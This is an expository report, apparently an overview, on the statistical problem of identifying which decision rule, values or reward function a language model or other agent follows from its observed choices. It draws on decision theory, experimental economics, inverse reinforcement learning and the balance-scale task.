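# Identifying which decision rule an AI follows from its choices

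## What it means to say that a model follows a decision rule

A decision rule is a function from a described situation to a choice, or to probabilities over choices. "Take whichever option pays more on average" is a decision rule, and so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Economists and psychologists have long tried to infer the rules people use from their choices. Researchers now do the same with large language models. They give a model a set of choice problems, compare its answers with what various rules recommend, and conclude that it follows causal decision theory, say, or plays tit-for-tat, or holds certain values. This matters because people increasingly let models decide for them. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that someone who delegates an allocation problem to a model cannot state in advance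 her preferences for every decision it will face, so the model's own tendencies determine the rest.

When several rules recommend the answers a model gives, those answers are not enough to identify which rule it follows. How often that happens depends on the questions, the list of rules under consideration, and what "follows" means.

### Rules, items and predictions

An *item* is one choice problem put to the model. The *candidate set* is the list of rules that a researcher considers as possible explanations of the model's choices. A *prediction matrix* is a table with a row for each rule, a column for each item, and in each cell the choice that a model following the rule would make. In the example below, the last two rows are the prediction matrix and the two rows above them describe the items. Where a cell lists two amounts, each has a 50% chance of being the payoff. A model following the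 expected-payoff rule chooses the option with the higher average payoff, and one following the worst-case rule chooses the option with the higher minimum payoff.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 for sure | $20 or $10 | $30 for sure | $8 or $2 | $40 for sure |
| Option B | $5 for sure | $12 or $4 | $40 or $0 | $9 for sure | $100 or $0 |
| Expected-payoff rule | A | A | A | B | **B** |
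| Worst-case rule | A | A | A | B | **A** |

Of the five items, only item 5 is a *discriminating item*, meaning one on which at least two candidate rules recommend different choices. A model that always follows the expected-payoff rule still agrees with the worst-case rule on the other four, so the choice of items alone guarantees an 80% match with the wrong rule. If *d* of *n* items discriminate between two rules, a model that always follows one rule matches the other on a fraction 1 − *d*/*n* of the items. With one discriminating item in a hundred, the match would be 99%.

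Mistakes make it even harder to tell which rule a chooser follows. If the *error rate*, the probability that a chooser departs from what its rule recommends, is 10% on every item, the expected match is 90% with the right rule and 74% with the wrong one. The whole gap comes from item 5. A match rate reported without the prediction matrix is therefore very little evidence of which rule the chooser follows.

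### Why more answers may not help

On items 1 to 4 the two rules are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that they predict the same choice on every item. A researcher who put those four items to a model ten thousand times could estimate its error rate very precisely but would learn nothing about which rule it follows, because the answers would be equally probable under either. Even one answer to item 5 would help distinguish the rules. At a 10% error rate, a choice of B on that item is nine times as probable under the expected-payoff rule as under the worst-case rule.

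*Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992) uses a standard distinction in econometrics between statistical inference, which concerns the conclusions a finite sample supports, and *identification*, which concerns the conclusions a sample of unlimited size would support. Larger samples make the inferences a researcher can already make more precise, but they do not permit new kinds of inference. When models agree wherever there are data and differ elsewhere, Manski argues that researchers can only judge which is more plausible or gather new data where the models differ. In this report's terms, gathering those data means adding a discriminating item.

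Identification can also be *partial*, when the data narrow the candidate set but leave more than one rule. Suppose the candidate set now includes a best-case rule, which takes the option with the higher maximum payoff, and the researcher asks only items 1, 2, 4 and 5. A model that reliably chooses B on item 5 is not following the worst-case rule. But the expected-payoff and best-case rules both recommend A, A, B, B on these four items, so repeating them cannot distinguish the two rules, whereas asking item 3 would.

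### Fit, generalization and implementation

Saying that a model follows rule R can mean three things, each a stronger claim than the last. The *fit claim* is that the model's choices agree with R on the items it was asked about, up to some error rate. The *generalization claim* is that its choices would also agree with R on new items. The *implementation claim* is that the model carries out R internally, computing the quantities that R compares and choosing based on the result.

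The answers and the prediction matrix are enough to test the fit claim. The generalization claim is harder to test, for a classic reason given by the philosopher Saul Kripke, which *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies to language models. If a person has never added numbers as large as 57, her record fits addition, but it fits equally well an operation called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The same problem arises with decision rules. For example, "Maximize the expected payoff when less than $1,000 is at stake, and otherwise protect the worst case" fits an expected-payoff chooser's answers to all five items in the table. A researcher may reasonably leave such contrived rules out of the candidate set, but that exclusion rests on an assumption rather than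 on the data.

This difficulty also arises in practice. Barman and colleagues plotted models' accuracy at addition against the length of the answer. Every model scored almost perfectly within its training range, but failed to generalize, and its accuracy collapsed beyond that range. Support for a claim that a model generalizes comes from success on new items that deliberately extend the tested range in stakes, length or subject matter, and from success when only the presentation changes.

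The way options are presented can strongly affect a model's choices. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had seemed to hold. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested newer models and found that each had a measurable default attitude to risk, but these preferences also shifted with the way the options were presented. A model that responds to labels still follows a decision rule, since a rule takes the *described* situation as its input, but the rule is not about payoffs alone.

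Even perfect generalization would not show that the model implements the rule. The philosopher W. V. Quine illustrated this point in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970) with a story about Danish schoolboys learning English. Some learn from an old-fashioned grammar and others from a modern one, but the two grammars generate the same infinite set of sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* every boy's speech, but each *guides* only the boys who learned from it. Quine reserved "guiding" for rules that the speaker knows and can state. He doubted that it meant much to say that one of two equivalent grammars guides a speaker unconsciously without a criterion for telling which one.

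With a language model, researchers can look for such a criterion inside the computation. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, requires claims about mechanism to rest on causal interventions that test whether the supposed mechanism produces the behavior. Examples include disabling a component (ablation) and replacing internal values with values from another run (activation patching). Answers to prompts are much weaker evidence for such claims. *Representation Without Control* (2026) examines the realization effect, a human tendency to take different risks after a settled loss than after a loss on paper. Only the framing of the prompt conveys whether a loss is settled, so a model that reacts to surface wording could show the effect without representing the distinction.

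### Newcomb's problem

Many of the rules that researchers try to find in language models come from philosophical decision theory, and one puzzle can introduce them. The physicist William Newcomb devised it and Robert Nozick brought it into philosophy in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which such predictions have been right 99% of the time.

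| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. If the probability that this box is full is *p*, taking only that box is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of *p*, so CDT recommends taking both.

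*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value when the act itself is treated as evidence. Taking one box is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw it, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If the agent takes both boxes, the opaque box has only a 1% chance of being full, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) describes EDT as maximizing E(U | A = a), the expected utility among cases where the act is *a*, and CDT as maximizing E(U(a)), the expected utility if an outside intervention set the act to *a*.

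*Functional decision theory* (FDT) and *updateless decision theory* (UDT) focus on the procedure that produces an act rather than on the single act. An agent following FDT chooses the output that would lead to the best outcome if its decision procedure gave that output wherever it is run or predicted. An accurate predictor in effect contains a model of the procedure, so if the output were "both boxes", the predictor would have predicted that. Yudkowsky and Soares get the same $990,000 and $11,000 as for EDT, but they calculate these figures by supposing a change in the procedure's output, whereas EDT treats the act as evidence. UDT goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), in which an algorithm picks its output by considering every program that runs it. In the later form described in LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent selects the policy, a mapping from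 observations to actions, that is best according to the beliefs it held before observing anything. In Newcomb's problem the agent sees nothing informative before choosing, so its policy is equivalent to a single act, and UDT also recommends taking one box.

Newcomb's problem, then, distinguishes CDT from EDT, FDT and UDT. A model's choice to take one box is no evidence for EDT over FDT or UDT, so telling those three apart requires other problems. Ordinary decisions are even less useful. Yudkowsky and Soares show that CDT, EDT and FDT agree whenever everything that correlates with an act does so because the act causes it, and most everyday choices roughly meet this condition.

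The recommendations in the matrix also depend on details that a short prompt may leave out. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that in Newcomb's problem CDT recommends taking both boxes if the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns, but one box if it simulates the chooser's thoughts, because the chooser then cannot tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one. To identify which theory a model follows, a researcher needs to work out what each theory recommends for the exact wording used, but does not need to settle which answer is right, which philosophers have debated for 57 years without agreeing.

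Yudkowsky and Soares observe that one can read the formula for EDT as a constraint on how an agent evaluates its options, or as a step-by-step procedure that a machine could run. A model could therefore fit EDT on every item without implementing it, because it could satisfy the constraint without computing a conditional expectation.

### Decision theories, beliefs and values

A decision theory is a rule for choosing, given an agent's beliefs and its *values*, meaning what it wants. The theory does not supply the values, so two agents can follow the same theory while wanting opposite things. The philosopher James Joyce writes, in a line that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, that decision theories "should not be seen as offering competing theories of value".

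A single choice is hard to interpret because it depends on more than the agent's decision theory. Sjölander treats the agent's decision theory, its subjective model of the world and its utility as separate variables, and a change in any of them can change the act. An agent who follows CDT will take one box if it would give up more than $1,000 to avoid looking greedy. With the payoffs above, an agent who follows EDT will take both boxes if it believes the predictor is right less than 50.05% of the time. To exclude such cases, Neal stipulates that participants care only about the money they receive in that one episode, believe the description of the setup, and have no concern for the predictor's wealth. A prompt can state the same conditions, but inferring a decision theory from a model's one-boxing also requires assuming that the model adopts them, even though it will never spend the money.

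### How a language model becomes a subject

A researcher presents an item to a model as a written prompt, usually with instructions on how to answer. The model assigns a score to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. If the scores are *z₁*, *z₂* and so on, and the temperature is *T*, token *i* has a probability proportional to exp(*zᵢ*/*T*). If the only possible tokens are "A" and "B", and A's score is higher by 1, the model answers A 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches 0, it answers A almost always. The error rate in a study therefore depends partly on the temperature the experimenter chooses,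 and at low temperature a weak preference can look like a strict rule.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all randomness in practice. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) notes that commercially hosted models still vary a little from run to run at that setting, although two runs of word ratings mostly correlated above .96. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), Mistral Large's consistency across three runs of one task was 0.911 at temperature 0 and 0.611 at temperature 1.5.

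Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. Each draw then samples a line of reasoning followed by an answer, so the probability of choosing A is an average over all the lines of reasoning the model might produce. The model may take both boxes in one draw after reasoning that they are already filled, and take one box in the next after using the 99% figure to calculate expected payoffs. The same model can have quite different choice probabilities with reasoning switched off, so a finding about one setting may not hold for the other.

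Researchers usually draw many answers to the same item from a model, but these all come from one subject, unlike the answers of different participants in a human experiment. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), for instance, reports an earlier dataset of 60 "LLM-participants" per model. Resampling them, as that study did, shows how precise an estimate for that one model is, but not how much models differ from one another. If 40 out of 60 people take one box, the group may contain two types of chooser, whereas 40 out of 60 draws from one model may simply reflect a rule that assigns a probability of about two thirds to one-boxing. Averaging the draws can also hide patterns in them. For example, the responses in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), a study of rule-following in invented languages, could be multimodal, clustering around more than one kind of answer.

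Statisticians use the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of counting dependent observations as independent, and Lin asks researchers to choose their unit of analysis before the experiment. A thousand draws on one wording of Newcomb's problem estimate the one-boxing rate for that wording to within about three percentage points. For a claim about how the model treats Newcomb's problem across wordings, those draws count as one observation, and a hundred draws on each of ten wordings count as ten. Lin also wants researchers to record the exact prompts, model version, temperature and date, because a provider can update a model without notice, and the same prompt may then go to a different model.

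## Why different rules can produce the same choices

A choice depends on an agent's beliefs and values as well as its decision theory, so different combinations of the three can produce the same choice, sometimes on every question a researcher could ask. Economists have worked out the extent of this problem in simple bargaining games, and computer scientists have done the same for agents that act over many steps.

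### A fair offer from a selfish proposer

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share; otherwise, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists took this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski pointed out in *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games* (2002) that a selfish proposer will also offer half if she expects responders to refuse any smaller offer.

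His example, which he restates in *Measuring Expectations* (2004), combines two utility functions with three beliefs to make six types of proposer. Let the sum be $12. A selfish proposer maximizes her own expected payoff. A fair-minded proposer maximizes the expected product of the two payoffs, which is largest at an even split if the chance of acceptance is the same for every offer. The beliefs are about how likely a responder is to accept an offer of *c* dollars. A proposer who expects lenient responders thinks this probability rises steadily from 1/2 at *c* = 0 to 1 at *c* = 6. One who expects firm responders thinks it is *c*/(12 − *c*) up to *c* = 6 and 1 above that. One who expects harsh responders thinks it is *c*/12.

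| Responders the proposer expects | Chance that $3 succeeds | Chance that $6 succeeds | Chance that $8 succeeds | Selfish proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 75% | 100% | 100% | $3 | $6 |
| Firm | 33% | 100% | 100% | $6 | $6 |
| Harsh | 25% | 50% | 67% | $6 | $8 |

The two proposers who expect firm responders both offer $6. For the selfish one, offering $3 is worth 1/3 × $9 = $3, offering $6 is worth $6 for certain, and offering $8 is worth $4. For the fair-minded one, the expected products are 1/3 × 9 × 3 = 9 for the $3 offer, 6 × 6 = 36 for the $6 offer, and 4 × 8 = 32 for the $8 offer.

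Four of the six types offer $6, so a researcher can infer very little from that offer alone. Assuming what proposers believe makes the offer informative, but the conclusion then depends on the assumption. An offer of $6 indicates a fair-minded proposer if all proposers expect lenient responders, but a selfish one if they all expect harsh responders. A language model that offers half could likewise be fair-minded or selfish, just as a model that cooperates with a copy of itself may simply care about the copy's payoff.

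### Bounds instead of a single answer

Economists usually get around the problem by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that everyone knows the true probabilities. In this game, proposers would know how often responders accept each offer. Manski finds this implausible because people forming expectations face the same difficulties of inference as the economists studying them, and economists often disagree about the probabilities. Castillo and Cross (2004), in *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments*, add that the assumption is especially awkward in an experiment meant to discover how many people of each type there are, because the subjects would already have to know this.

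Castillo and Cross therefore drop the assumption. Their method puts informative bounds on the distribution of types, though it does not generally identify it. For example, suppose that in the $12 game 20% of proposers offer $3, 70% offer $6 and 10% offer $8. Those who offer $3 are selfish, those who offer $8 are fair-minded, and those who offer $6 could be either. The selfish share is therefore between 20% and 90%.

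*Bounding Preference Parameters under Different Assumptions About Beliefs* (Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger, 2010) shows how much weak assumptions about beliefs can narrow such an interval, using an investment game. A sender and a responder each start with $6. The sender either keeps her money or invests all of it, in which case the experimenters double it and pass it to the responder. The responder can then send her any amount he likes, up to $18 if she invested and $6 if she did not. Of 38 senders, 24 invested.

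In their model, a sender invests when

β × (expected return if she invests − expected return if she keeps − 6) + θ + ε > 0.

Here β is the weight she puts on money, θ is her gain from investing apart from the money returned, such as satisfaction at helping the responder, and ε is a random error with a standard normal distribution. The expected returns are her beliefs, which her choice does not reveal. Investing could leave her from $12 worse off to $12 better off than keeping. To match the 63% who invested, θ must therefore be between 0.34 − 12β and 0.34 + 12β. At β = 0.117, the researchers' eventual estimate, that range is −1.07 to 1.74.

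If we assume only that no sender expects to get back less after investing than after keeping, then she expects to lose at most $6 by investing, and the top of the range falls to 1.04. The range still includes zero, so the choices still do not show whether senders care about anything except money. Assuming rational expectations would narrow the possibilities to a line of (β, θ) pairs but not to a single pair, because if all senders hold the same correct belief, there are no differences in belief from which to estimate how strongly beliefs affect investment.

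A range like this is a legitimate result, and sometimes the only one that can be honestly reported. *Measuring Belief-Dependent Preferences without Information about Beliefs* (Bellemare and Sebald, 2019) derives bounds on how much reciprocity and guilt aversion affect behavior. These motives are difficult cases because they depend on beliefs. The equivalent for a test of decision rules is to report every candidate rule that the answers have not excluded.

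### Asking about beliefs, or fixing them

Asking people what they believe can give a sharper answer. After the investment game, Bellemare and colleagues asked senders how many out of 100 responders would return various amounts. When they added these stated beliefs to the model, they estimated θ at 0.569, with a standard error of 0.241. Dividing θ by β gives a non-monetary benefit from investing worth about $4.90 to the average sender. With 38 senders the estimate is rough, but it is clearly above zero, which could not be established from the choices alone.

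A much larger experiment tested whether stated beliefs improve predictions. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, had 377 members of a Dutch survey panel propose splits of €10 in the ultimatum game and then estimate how many people out of 100 would accept each possible offer. They fitted one model using these estimates and another that assumed rational expectations, then used both to predict the choices of 260 other panel members in the dictator game. In that game the responder has to accept whatever the proposer gives, so beliefs about refusal no longer matter and a selfish proposer gives nothing.

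The rational-expectations model predicted that 67% of dictators would give nothing and almost none would give €4.50, which was the most common gift. The model with stated beliefs predicted the distribution quite well. Its simulations also showed the ambiguity Manski described within one population. Young, highly educated men and older, less educated men made similar, near-even offers in the ultimatum game, but the younger men did so because they thought lower offers would be rejected, and the older men because they disliked inequality.

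Stated beliefs can also be unreliable. The Dutch proposers gave lower chances of acceptance when asked how many people would accept than when asked how many would reject, and the researchers had to model this framing effect and remove it. People may also adjust their stated beliefs to justify a choice they have just made. In the investment game, the experimenters checked for this by having about a third of the participants state their beliefs without playing. These observers' answers did not differ significantly from the senders'. With a language model, a researcher can prevent this kind of justification by asking for beliefs in a separate conversation, but must then assume that the model uses the same probabilities when it chooses.

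Another approach is to control what participants believe. In *On the Stochasticity of Ultimatum Games*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2022) replaced the responder with a computer and told proposers the exact probability that it would accept each offer. Proposers no longer had to guess, and they had little reason to be fair because the responder wasn't a person. Their offers were somewhat lower than those of a group who had to learn the probabilities by playing, but still well above the offer that maximized expected money.

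Fixing participants' beliefs removed one source of ambiguity, but risk attitude and skill with probabilities could still explain their choices. Strongly risk-averse participants offered more, as expected, since a higher offer is safer. So did participants who showed *probability matching*, which means betting on a 70% outcome about 70% of the time instead of every time. A prompt that states a predictor's accuracy fixes beliefs in the same way and leaves the same two explanations open.

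### What weak restrictions can recover

Researchers can also leave beliefs unmeasured and restrict them just enough to make the theory testable. In *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*, Castillo, Cross and Freer assume that people have *quasi-monotone* preferences, meaning that each person welcomes a change that leaves nobody with less money and gives her at least as large a gain as anyone else. Both purely selfish people and people who dislike inequality can satisfy this condition. The researchers also assume that proposers know responders have such preferences, and that proposers think one offer is at least as likely to succeed as another if every responder would prefer it.

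They prove from these assumptions that a proposer's offers must satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), a consistency condition on choices from budgets. The proof has two main steps. First, if both players' payoffs rise by the same amount, the responder likes the offer better, so the proposer thinks it at least as likely to succeed. She also likes the larger payoffs better, so she prefers the new offer. Second, this means there is always a nearby offer she would prefer, and consistent choices by someone with such preferences satisfy GARP.

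The researchers tested this by having 83 students make offers in nine ultimatum games that differed in the sum available and the cost of giving. In one game, the responder received $3 for each dollar the proposer gave up. Sixty-nine students never violated GARP, and nine of the other 14 violated it only negligibly. By comparison, simulated choosers who picked at random violated it about 90% of the time. When asked about their beliefs, 81% of the students gave answers that fit the assumption about responders.

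The result is evidence that most proposers ranked the available offers consistently. That ranking combines how much a proposer likes an outcome with how likely she thinks it is, so a selfish proposer and a fair-minded one can both choose consistently. Even budget choices that involve no beliefs usually fit many utility functions. Such weak restrictions can show that an ordering exists, but not what motive lies behind it. Stronger restrictions can identify more. *An empirical model of non-equilibrium behavior in games* (Kline, 2018) gives sufficient conditions for choices in games to identify a single version of a model in which people reason strategically to a limited extent and in several different ways. The credibility of such a result depends on how plausible those conditions are.

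### Many rewards behind one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behavior. The agent moves between states, and its *policy* specifies which action it chooses in each one. A *reward function* assigns a number to each move. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward, where later rewards may count for less. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterizes all the reward functions that make an observed policy optimal. These always include the function that assigns zero to every move, because every policy then has a total reward of zero.

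Excluding that function still leaves many others. Suppose a robot can take a left corridor to an office or a right corridor to a storeroom, with no discounting. Under a "delivery" reward, reaching the office is worth 10 and reaching the storeroom is worth 4. Under a "corridor" reward, entering the left corridor is worth 10, reaching the office is worth nothing, and reaching the storeroom is still worth 4. Under either reward, the left route totals 10 and the right route totals 4, so the robot goes left. If the office is locked and the left corridor becomes a dead end, a robot with the delivery reward goes right, while one with the corridor reward still goes left.

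Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove exactly which reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment. They are the ones that a researcher can turn into each other by combining three kinds of change:

- She can multiply every reward by the same positive number.
- She can add γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for each move from state *s* to state *s′*, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. This is *potential shaping*. Along a whole path the additions cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.
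- She can redistribute reward among the possible results of an action, provided that the action's expected reward stays the same. This lets her change the reward for a move that never happens in any way she likes.

In the robot's case, setting Φ to 10 in the left corridor and 0 elsewhere moves the reward from arriving at the office to entering the corridor. Shaping alone would subtract the 10 if a robot reached a dead end. But no robot ever reached a dead end in the original building, so behavior there is compatible with any reward for reaching one, including zero.

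These results describe the best case, in which the researcher knows how the agent ranks every policy. If she sees only an optimal policy, more reward functions fit, because she cannot tell how the agent ranks the others. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that the ambiguity can persist even with infinite data. The paper compares sources of data, such as demonstrations and comparisons between paths, by which changes to the reward function would leave the data the same. It also compares uses of a reward function by which changes would not affect the result. For example, a researcher does not need to choose between the delivery and corridor rewards to predict what the robot will do in the original building, but she does need to choose to predict what it will do after someone locks the office.

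One remedy is therefore to vary the environment. Skalse and Abate report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining information from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. The locked office is a discriminating item because AIs with different goals behave differently when they encounter it.

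### When the agent may be irrational

So far we have assumed that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a researcher can infer without this assumption. They describe an agent as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is its reward function and *p* is its *planner*, a function that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. The researcher observes the policy *p*(*R*) and wants to recover *R*.

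Without assumptions about an AI's planner, the process that turns its reward function into a policy, an observer cannot rule out any reward function. Every policy is compatible with every reward function, because the planner could be one that produces that policy whatever the reward.

| Agent | Value of returning it | Value of keeping it | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | −1 | Takes the highest value | Returns it |
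| Anti-rational, with the reward reversed | −1 | 1 | Takes the lowest value | Returns it |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Returns wallets regardless of value | Returns it |

The rational and anti-rational agents will act alike everywhere. If −*p* is the planner that treats every reward function as *p* would treat its opposite, then −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same policy as *p* applied to *R*. A locked door could distinguish the robot's two rewards, but no new environment can distinguish these two agents. The difference still matters a great deal to anyone who wants to give the agent what it values. The researchers cite a proof that, when any reward function is possible, every policy a helper could adopt has some reward function under which it is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

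Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation makes matters worse. They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no pair that fits the behavior can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few extra lines of code turn the policy into the indifferent agent, or into an agent that gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. These empty explanations are therefore close to the simplest possible. Reversing both planner and reward takes only a couple of minus signs, so simplicity cannot separate a sensible explanation from its opposite either.

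They also argue that an explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex, because it has to include the strength of each bias. For example, anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much someone will pay, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of the planner would have to include that difference. This argument is a conjecture with qualitative support. The results about simplicity also depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-character name. The researchers reply that the operations they need are short in any reasonable language.

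They propose adding what they call *normative assumptions*, about what the agent is likely to value or what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. People agree fairly often about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions. Assuming that the agent usually does better than chance by its own standards is enough to exclude the anti-rational agent, but local mistakes are harder to identify. In the earlier example of five items, a model that takes $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing may be choosing the option with the better worst case, or it may have miscalculated the average. The researcher has to decide which answers count as errors before she can infer a rule.

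### When the assumed behavior is slightly wrong

Researchers deal with irrationality by assuming a *behavioral model*, a specific link between reward and policy. One common model assumes that the agent is optimal. Another is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the expected return from taking that action and then acting optimally, and β sets how strongly the agent favors better actions. People fit neither model exactly, so it matters how much error a wrong model causes.

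Skalse and Abate give a precise condition under which an error in a researcher's model of an agent is harmless. Suppose the researcher only wants to know how the agent ranks policies, and her model would recover that ranking if it were correct. The error is harmless exactly when the agent's real behavior is what her model would predict from another reward function with the same ranking. A wrong value of β meets this condition, because doubling β has the same effect on choices as doubling every reward, which does not change the ranking.

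A researcher who assumes the wrong discount factor (γ) can mispredict an agent's choices. Suppose an agent takes an apple now over a pear one step later. If the researcher assumes γ = 0.9, she concludes that the pear is worth at most 1.11 times as much as the apple. But if γ is actually 0.5, the apple could be worth 10 and the pear 18, because the delayed pear would be worth only 0.5 × 18 = 9. She would then wrongly expect the agent to trade the pear for something worth 12. Errors like this are likely with human subjects, because most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, and behavioral research suggests that they do not.

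In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate conclude that a very mild error in the behavioral model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Their theorems show that this is possible, but not how often it happens. In an experimental study that Skalse and Abate discuss, Chan and colleagues also found that wrong models could cause large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

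An assumed error rate is also a model of behavior, and it can be wrong. Suppose a researcher assumes that a language model errs on 10% of its answers, whatever the item. If the language model actually follows the expected-payoff rule but always miscalculates the gamble in item 5, it will choose the sure $40 every time. After a few repetitions, the researcher will be almost certain that it follows the worst-case rule.

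## Designing questions on which the candidate rules disagree

A researcher can work out in advance where the candidate rules disagree, then ask the model many different questions of that kind, so that one recurring mistake doesn't determine which rule it seems to follow. Psychologists studying children had a workable procedure for this by 1976, and it needs little change for language models.

### From rules to items

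In the balance-scale task, which Robert Siegler used in *Three Aspects of Cognitive Development* (1976), a child sees a beam with blocks on either side of a pivot and predicts whether it will tip left, tip right or balance. The correct method is to multiply the number of blocks on each side by their distance from the pivot and compare the products. Many children do something simpler. Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, describe the rules that researchers have proposed:

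- Rule I: compare the numbers of blocks and ignore distance.
- Rule II: compare the numbers of blocks, and compare distances only if the numbers are equal.
- Rule III: consider both, but guess when they point in opposite directions.
- Addition rule: add the number of blocks to the distance on each side and compare the sums.
- Rule IV: multiply, and compare the products.

The researcher first states each rule exactly enough that it gives an answer to any problem, then applies every rule to every problem she might pose. Here is the resulting prediction matrix for five problems, without Rule III. "3 at 1" means three blocks at distance 1.

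| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left side | 3 at 1 | 4 at 3 | 3 at 1 | 3 at 2 | 2 at 2 |
| Right side | 3 at 4 | 2 at 4 | 2 at 4 | 1 at 5 | 1 at 4 |
| Rule I | Balance | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Rule II | Right | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Addition rule | Right | Left | Right | Right | Right |
| Rule IV | Right | Left | Right | Left | Balance |

All four rules agree on problem B, so she drops it from the comparison. She may still want to ask it, because a child who gets it wrong is probably guessing or has misunderstood the task.

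Only problem A separates Rule I from Rule II. Problem C separates both of them from Rule IV, but not Rule IV from the addition rule. If every conflict problem in a test resembled C, children who add would answer them all correctly and appear to be multiplying. Detecting these children takes problems like D and E, so a researcher who adds a candidate rule may also need to add problems. Problem E also shows why it helps to record the answer itself and not just whether it was right, since Rule I and the addition rule both give wrong answers to E, but in opposite directions.

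Rule III has no fixed answer to problems B to E. A child who follows it should give each answer about a third of the time, so a researcher can recognize this pattern only over several problems.

It also helps to vary the numbers within each type of problem. Siegler's rules imply that the size of the difference between the two products doesn't matter. A rival theory holds that children weigh blocks against distance by degrees instead of following a discrete rule, so they should do better when the products are further apart. Hofman and colleagues compared statistical versions of the two theories. For 779 children who took a paper test, a model with discrete rules fitted best. For 808 children who played an online version with a time limit, feedback and rewards, the best model combined discrete groups with an effect of the size of the difference. The children and the conditions both differed,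 so the comparison does not show which mattered, but a rule inferred from one format may not hold in another.

### How far apart two rules need to be

The *pairwise distance* between two rules is the number of items on which they lead to different choices. In the matrix above, the distance is 1 between Rules I and II, 2 between Rule IV and either Rule II or the addition rule, and 4 between Rule I and the addition rule. A child who follows Rule I and slips only on problem A can therefore produce a record that matches Rule II on every item.

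Suppose that each item has two possible answers, that the chooser errs independently on each with probability ε, and that the researcher picks whichever of two rules matches more answers. Items on which the rules agree count equally for both, so only the *d* discriminating items matter. If *d* is odd, she picks the wrong rule when the chooser errs on more than half of them:

P(wrong rule) = Σ C(*d*, *j*) ε^*j* (1 − ε)^(*d* − *j*), summed over all *j* greater than *d*/2.

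| Discriminating items | Wrong rule, 10% error rate | Wrong rule, 30% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 16.3% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 15 | Under 0.01% | 5.0% |

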